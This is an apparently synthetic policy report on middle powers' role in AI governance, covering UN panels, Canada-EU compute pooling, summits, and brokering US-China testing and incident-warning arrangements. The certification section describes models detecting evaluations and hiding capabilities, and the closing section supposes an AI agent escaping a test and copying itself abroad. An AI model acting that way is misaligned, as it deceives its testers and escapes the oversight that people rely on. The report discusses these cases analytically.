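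The United States asked for a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports a vote of 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as The Republic reported. Paraguay joined Pax Silica eight months later.

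The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers attended. Tanner and colleagues call the Dialogue the first international AI forum open to all 193 member states alongside companies and civil society. The co-chairs' summary lists common concerns, such as unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children, but it does not commit any government to act on them.

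Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that the United States and China still hold most of the chips and computing power. A vote cannot change that, just as votes could not change trade rules in 1974. The panel can still help governments that have few experts of their own. It needs little from the US government, since its members serve in a personal capacity and work mostly from published research.

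### Canada, Germany and the European Union

Smaller coalitions have tried to pool resources directly. On 8 December 2025, Canada and Germany announced a Digital Alliance (Government of Canada, *Joint statement by Canada’s Minister Solomon and Germany’s Minister Wildberger*, 2025). In February 2026, they signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce "strategic dependencies" (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In April, Finland agreed to explore joining it (Government of Canada, *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, 2026).

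Canada has a strong motive to find other partners because it depends on American technology companies and is in a trade war with the United States. Before its summit with the EU in October, a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts proposed a Middle Power Charter modelled on the Atlantic Charter of 1941. In *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, Tapscott (2026) proposed adding an alliance whose members would share computing centres, research and technical standards, while each kept enough capacity of its own to run essential services if the alliance collapsed. He accepted that middle powers could not force American or Chinese laboratories to stop.

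The Canada-EU summit in Montreal on 29 and 30 October produced an "Alliance for the Future". Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026) includes joint work on cloud services, computing and AI models among the alliance's aims. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) lists more than 20 measures. The most concrete for AI is Canada's entry into EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. The two sides concluded a digital trade agreement. Canada hopes to become the EU's first associate member, but Xinhua's *Canada-EU summit closes with launch of "Alliance for the Future"* (2026) reports that the two sides have until the 2027 summit to define what that means.

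EuroHPC has 14 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and companies computing time and support. Canadian researchers and businesses can apply to use JUPITER, a machine in Germany. McLauchlan (2026), in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, quotes Solomon calling it "a compute power no one can build alone". The partners also plan a direct transatlantic data cable because about 80 per cent of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States.

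These benefits go only to members, which should make the coalition harder to break up than a voting bloc. But JUPITER runs on about 24,000 Nvidia processors, so pooling access to it does not protect Canada from a change in American export policy.

Many of the same governments have also accepted Pax Silica, a separate offer from Washington. Brookings notes that Pax Silica's members include Japan, South Korea and the EU, all partners that Brookings's own plan for pooling AI resources depends on. France at first opposed the EU's entry. The two commitments are compatible for now, because Pax Silica does not stop its members from sharing computers. They would conflict if Washington asked members to buy American systems instead of a shared alternative.

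### The money compared

Canada's government has committed C$2 billion to computing power, while Meta plans to invest C$13 billion in a single data centre in Alberta, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Council that the real digital divide was between a handful of companies and every government, including the American one.

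The gap remains large even with European money added. EuroHPC has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, and Canada has offered to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, which is effectively taking over the German developer Aleph Alpha. With Canada's C$2 billion, that makes roughly $10 billion, most of it spread over several years. At their 2026 rate, the five largest American spenders reach that sum in less than a week. It is about 2 per cent of what Leicht thought a group of democracies would need to build frontier models.

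Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that middle powers should stop trying to match the superpowers' spending and form small groups with complementary strengths. Her example is the supply chain for optical chip components, in which French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each make a different part. She expects such groups to turn individual weaknesses into collective bargaining power. That would require governments to act together when one member comes under pressure, and ordinary trade between companies is little evidence that governments would do so. Because one of the companies is American, Washington could also interrupt the chain as easily as any member could.

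Pooled purchasing may be a better use of limited money. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* identifies scale as the main constraint on Britain and Canada and recommends that they deploy AI together. It points to Canada's entry into SAFE, the EU's €150 billion defence fund. Joining the fund lets Canadian companies compete for its contracts. A similar arrangement for AI could guarantee Cohere or Mistral enough customers to keep a reasonable alternative to American models on the market.

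### Whether Britain can lead

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly saw the need for cooperation and that Britain should help advance it. Britain has unusual expertise in its AI Security Institute, and it will chair the G20 in 2027, when it plans to propose a set of international AI principles called the Manchester Compact.

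But Britain's dependence on Washington makes it an awkward leader for countries that want insurance against American decisions. Stan (2026, *'Rise to this moment'*) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham used his first UN speech, in September, to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States while seeking global rules that President Trump rejects. Canada has gone further in joining European programmes, and the EU has a larger market. Britain would be a stronger candidate to organise shared testing of models, because other governments need expertise in testing and cannot easily get it from Washington.

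### What groups can obtain

The EU has had the clearest success with AI companies. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed its code of practice for general-purpose models, which covers transparency, copyright and safety, while Meta refused. The signatories wanted to keep selling to a market of about 450 million people, and no member state could offer them an exemption from the law behind the code. That market gives the EU influence over what companies sell in Europe but not over US export decisions, so it did not get Europe an exemption from the American order that shut off Fable 5 in June 2026.

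Groups of states not bound by a common law have obtained institutions, treaty wording and access to one another's resources. None has forced a great power to give up something valuable, such as its warheads or its control over chip exports. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could make a stronger threat with their chokepoints in the chip supply chain together than separately, but South Korea and Japan rely on American troops for their defence.

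The EU and Canada will probably agree by the end of 2027 on a form of association that gives Canada access to more EU programmes but no vote on EU law. A group of middle states is very unlikely by then to train a model equal to the best American ones or to jointly withhold chip supplies. Shared testing is more likely because it is cheap and a few countries can start it without waiting for the rest.

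## Could middle states broker between US and Chinese AI rules?

The Cold War go-betweens did best when both rivals already wanted a settlement but lacked a practical means of reaching it. In 2026 the United States and China held official talks on AI, so both seem to want at least a limited understanding. Middle states would like to help shape it. According to CERRE, they favour soft law and rules that many countries share, partly because foreign companies hold most of the private power in AI.

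### What there would be to broker

A go-between could work on four subjects, and the two governments' positions fit together better on some than on others.

| Subject | American position | Chinese position | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Voluntary, with up to 30 days' government access before release | Compulsory assessment of public services that could sway opinion | Compatible on cyber and biological dangers, not on political content |
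| Incident warnings | Some state laws require reports; no general federal duty | Companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours | Compatible if both define an incident the same way |
| Limits on dangerous development | President Trump opposes global rules | Officials want AI to stay under human control | Agreement on a principle, none on limits |
| Recognition of each other's checks | No federal certificate to recognise | Assessment and registration before launch | In conflict |

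Test methods are the easiest area for middle states to broker. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network should give the same result in Beijing as in Washington if both run it the same way. Chinese assessors also look for content that violates "core socialist values", but the two sides could agree on cyber tests and leave that out. Test questions are harder to share, because a good set on engineering a virus would help anyone trying to make one. Middle states could instead work on procedure, such as how many attempts a model gets and which tools it may use. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

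Limits on AI development mean little unless each side can check that the other is complying. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025) describe six ways to do this, including security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor chips, and protection for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually rely on these methods, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology.

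Middle states could help with one part of verification, counting chips. Samsung and SK Hynix know how much high-bandwidth memory they ship, and TSMC knows how many processors it makes. Their records would give a rough ceiling on the computing power in American data centres, but would not cover the processors that China makes for itself.

Under the Common Criteria arrangement, member governments already accept one another's security certificates for products such as smart cards and firewalls. India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea issue certificates that Washington accepts, so middle states can certify technology for a great power. But since 2014 members have had to accept a certificate only if the product was evaluated against jointly written requirements or the scrutiny was fairly light, and China has never joined.

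### Tran's theory of brokerage

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics expects certifiers of this kind to gain authority over AI. The argument starts with the difficulty of explaining what models do. A large model can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and even its developer often cannot trace why it gave a particular answer. Software that explains answers mostly rationalises them afterwards, and two such tools can give contradictory reasons for the same output. One image classifier labelled huskies as wolves when there was snow in the background.

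Secrecy adds to the problem. Companies keep weights and training data private for profit, and governments increasingly treat them as security assets. Even the EU's AI Act, which is stricter about transparency than most laws, limits disclosure to what is "strictly necessary" without defining the phrase.

Regulators therefore check procedures. Tran compares this to medicine, where regulators relied on trials, staged approval and monitoring after sale to approve drugs without fully knowing why they worked. If neither Washington nor Beijing can inspect the other's models, each needs someone else to vouch for them. Tran expects authority to pass to whoever runs credible audits and certification. A "technological swing state", with technical skill and working relations with both powers, could fill that role.

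The theory has three kinds of uncertainty, and in each of Tran's cases a state uses one of them.

| State | Strategy | Uncertainty | Tran's main evidence | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Delay and hedging | Which side's technology and rules will prevail | Waivers for its chip factories in China; top-tier status under the Biden chip rule | Washington withdrew the waivers and dropped the rule |
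| Singapore | Selective alignment: working with different partners on different tasks | How models behave inside | A governance framework, first issued in 2019, that industry groups use as a template | Most buyers need an American licence for advanced chips |
| India | Normative intermediation: changing what the debate is about | What AI rules should aim at | Language on development and inclusion at the 2023 G20 summit | Both rivals endorsed the New Delhi declaration |

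Tran acknowledges that this evidence is limited. The paper covers three countries that Tran chose, uses network theory as a way of thinking without measuring any network, and does not claim to offer a complete causal theory. It also leaves out Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, and says little about companies. A larger problem is that none of the three cases is a failure. Without a case in which a capable state tried to broker and failed, it is hard to know whether the strategies work or whether Tran picked countries that were already influential.

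South Korea bargained for time on behalf of Samsung and SK Hynix, and got it for a while, but it did not carry proposals or assurances between Washington and Beijing either.

Singapore comes closer to being a broker. In October 2023 it finished matching AI Verify, its testing framework, to the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, so that companies could follow both with less duplicated work. It seems to have done nothing comparable with Chinese rules, so the matching made trade with the United States easier but did not connect the two powers.

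### What a certificate is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington sees a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese model has an undisclosed dangerous ability. A Singaporean laboratory tests the model, using a method that detects such an ability 80 per cent of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when it is not. If the laboratory finds nothing, Washington can lower its estimate to about 5 per cent.

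Suppose the model can often tell when it is being tested and hides what it can do, so the laboratory detects the ability only three times in ten. A clean report then lowers the chance that the model has the ability only to about 16 per cent. Certificates are attractive because models are hard to inspect, but this also makes the certificates less reliable.

The comparison with medicine fails here because an AI model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. In a letter to the British government dated 29 November 2026, quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that there are "no known methods"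 for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. A certifier could still report honestly on what it tested, but it could not promise that a model is safe.

Drug regulators also have authority because they can keep a drug off a large market, whereas Singapore cannot keep a model out of the United States or China. Its certificate would matter only if one of those governments chose to rely on it, and both have their own testers.

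### Who can test frontier models

Swedish seismologists in the 1960s could detect Soviet nuclear tests without Moscow's cooperation because the shock waves reached their instruments in Sweden. AI testers, by contrast, have to ask for access to an unreleased model.

| What a middle state wants to test | Whose permission it needs |
|---|---|
| A Chinese open-weight model | Nobody's |
| An unreleased Chinese model, through an interface | The developer's |
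| The same model on the tester's own servers | The developer's and, under China's draft rules, an export licence if the model is powerful enough |
| A released American closed model | The developer's, as an ordinary customer |
| An unreleased American model | The developer's and, in practice, Washington's |

Britain has the strongest record of any middle state. Its AI Security Institute began with £100 million in 2023 and has tested American models before release. But the companies give it access voluntarily, and Washington has once asked them to withhold new models.

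Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and the EU also have public testing bodies, most of them much smaller. They belong to a network of institutes that ten members, including the United States, founded in November 2024. Singapore has led the network's joint tests, one of which compared how well models' safeguards held up in ten languages. China is not a member, but in February 2025 Chinese universities and laboratories formed an association that serves as its counterpart to the foreign institutes.

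Chinese developers have taken only small steps toward outside checks. Zhipu and 15 other companies signed safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. Each company promised to publish a framework describing the risks it would treat as intolerable. By the February 2025 deadline, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates had done so, but Zhipu had not. No Chinese developer seems to have let a foreign government test a frontier model before release.

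China also has more reason than the United States to want a third-party tester. American officials can download China's open models and test them, as they did with DeepSeek's. Beijing has no such access to the leading American models, whose developers do not offer them in China, and American companies have little reason to help Beijing get an outside report on their models. Washington's interest would grow if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, since American officials could no longer download and test them.

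Data centres are the part of AI most like the seismic signal from a nuclear test, because outsiders can detect them. Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest ones from satellite images and building permits, without the owners' consent. A middle state could do the same and publish the results. The US and China have their own satellites, but a neutral state's estimates would give them figures that neither had produced. These would show how much computing power a site has, but not what its owner is training there.

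### What the summits changed

If a middle state has real influence, it should have led the United States or China to make a commitment that it would not otherwise have made. Singapore's most direct attempt came in April 2025, when it gathered more than 100 participants from 11 countries to agree on research priorities for AI safety. Participants included staff of the leading American AI companies and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The *Singapore Consensus*, published that May, covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. It also identifies research that competitors can share because the results give nobody much of an edge, and compares this to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety.

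The document binds no government. In November 2026 Washington and Beijing were planning to compare methods of testing models before release, which matches the first subject on Singapore's list. But the list was broad enough to cover almost any talks on AI safety, and the alarm over Mythos and Fable 5 is a simpler explanation for the change in American policy.

The series of government AI summits offers a longer record.

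| Summit | United States | China | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Shared concern about catastrophic harm from frontier AI |
| Seoul, South Korea, May 2024 | Signed | Attended without signing | Work on risk thresholds; commitments by 16 companies |
| Paris, France, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
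| New Delhi, India, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI |

India got both the United States and China to endorse one text, a year after France had failed to. About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including Britain, which, like the United States, had refused to sign in Paris. India achieved this by asking for very little. The declaration is voluntary and deals mostly with spreading AI's benefits, through projects such as shared resources for public services and training for workers. Frontier companies separately promised to publish data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages.

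The United States did not change its position on global rules. On 20 February Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." India signed Pax Silica the same day. Tran's claim that India can change the terms of debate is fairly well supported, since development was the summit's main theme and both powers accepted it. There is no sign that either power then changed what it requires of its own developers.

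Britain has a better claim to have influenced the great powers. It announced its testing institute around the Bletchley summit, the United States announced one the same week, and several other governments followed. The American institute still exists under a new name. Washington was already working on AI testing, so Britain probably hastened a decision it would have made anyway. Britain is a close ally of the United States, so its success is weak evidence of what states in the middle can do.

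Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in that city in May 2024, but Switzerland has not yet shown that it can contribute more than a venue.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 will give it a forum that includes both the US and China. In September 2026 the government was presenting Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026), which cites Politico. On 30 November Prime Minister Burnham gave more detail about the proposed Manchester Compact, which would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for incident reporting and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The prime minister's office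 adds a fourth principle, beneficial use.

The Compact is still a proposal that no government has signed. Both rivals could easily accept human control, since their leaders endorsed a version of it in November. They have also agreed to warn each other of incidents, and a G20 text could extend those warnings to other countries. Independent checks would be the main advance, but agreement on them is least likely because testing is voluntary in the United States and the state handles assessment in China.

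Britain would be asking for compulsory outside checks that it does not yet require at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. This order makes some sense for a country that does not want to drive companies away, but it means Britain has no working system of such checks to show Washington or Beijing.

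Politico, as relayed by the Greek news site Enikos, reports other obstacles, including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. Washington and Beijing will probably both endorse some G20 language on human control by the end of 2027 if it stays voluntary, as they did in New Delhi. Neither is likely to sign a text that requires developers to admit outside testers.

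### The rivals talk to each other

Middle states are offering to help at a time when the US and China have less need of intermediaries. The two countries' leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of AI safety talks. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) said such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government seeking that insight wants to take part in the talks itself.

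China and the US held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match almost word for word. The White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing wrote "AI", and promised the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

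In a speech on 10 November setting out American aims, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither government had published much about how the warnings would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

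After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" at one point and only "major" operations at another, a difference that matters a great deal for drones and missile defence. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). The agreement goes further than the November 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is no easier to verify.

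The same meeting showed how far apart the two remain on rules. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told the regional summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). No public report as of early December says whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

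### What is left for a go-between

The US and China have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents but have not publicly defined one. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and copies itself to a server in another country. The definition would have to say whether that counts if the agent does no damage, and how many hours the developer has to find out. This work is slow and technical, and officials who meet a few times a year alongside trade talks will struggle to finish it.

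The Chinese side seems to want outside help in bridging the two countries' AI rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists grading risks, settling the reporting rules and giving more countries a say as subjects for the November dialogue. It also mentions third-party organisations that travel between the two sides, and quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator who thinks his state could build trust with China before Washington is ready. California, which has its own AI law and hosts most of the leading laboratories, might be a stronger candidate for broker than Singapore.

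Middle states also have their own interest in being warned about dangerous models, which could run on servers in Johor or Abu Dhabi. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not necessarily warn Malaysia or the Emirates. Middle states could build a wider warning system without the superpowers' permission, starting with incidents in their own data centres, and offer its reports to both powers. This would resemble Sweden's exchange of seismic data.

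A second meeting place would be useful if the direct talks stop. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue began inside the trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could halt it too. Scientists who kept working together in Singapore or Geneva could preserve the agreed test methods until official talks resumed, though only officials could commit their governments to using them.

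Neutral countries gave modest help to an earlier direct channel, the Moscow–Washington hotline. American and Soviet diplomats signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, while attending the disarmament committee there. The main cable ran through Stockholm and Helsinki, so the line depended on Swedish and Finnish territory, though neither country had any part in the messages.
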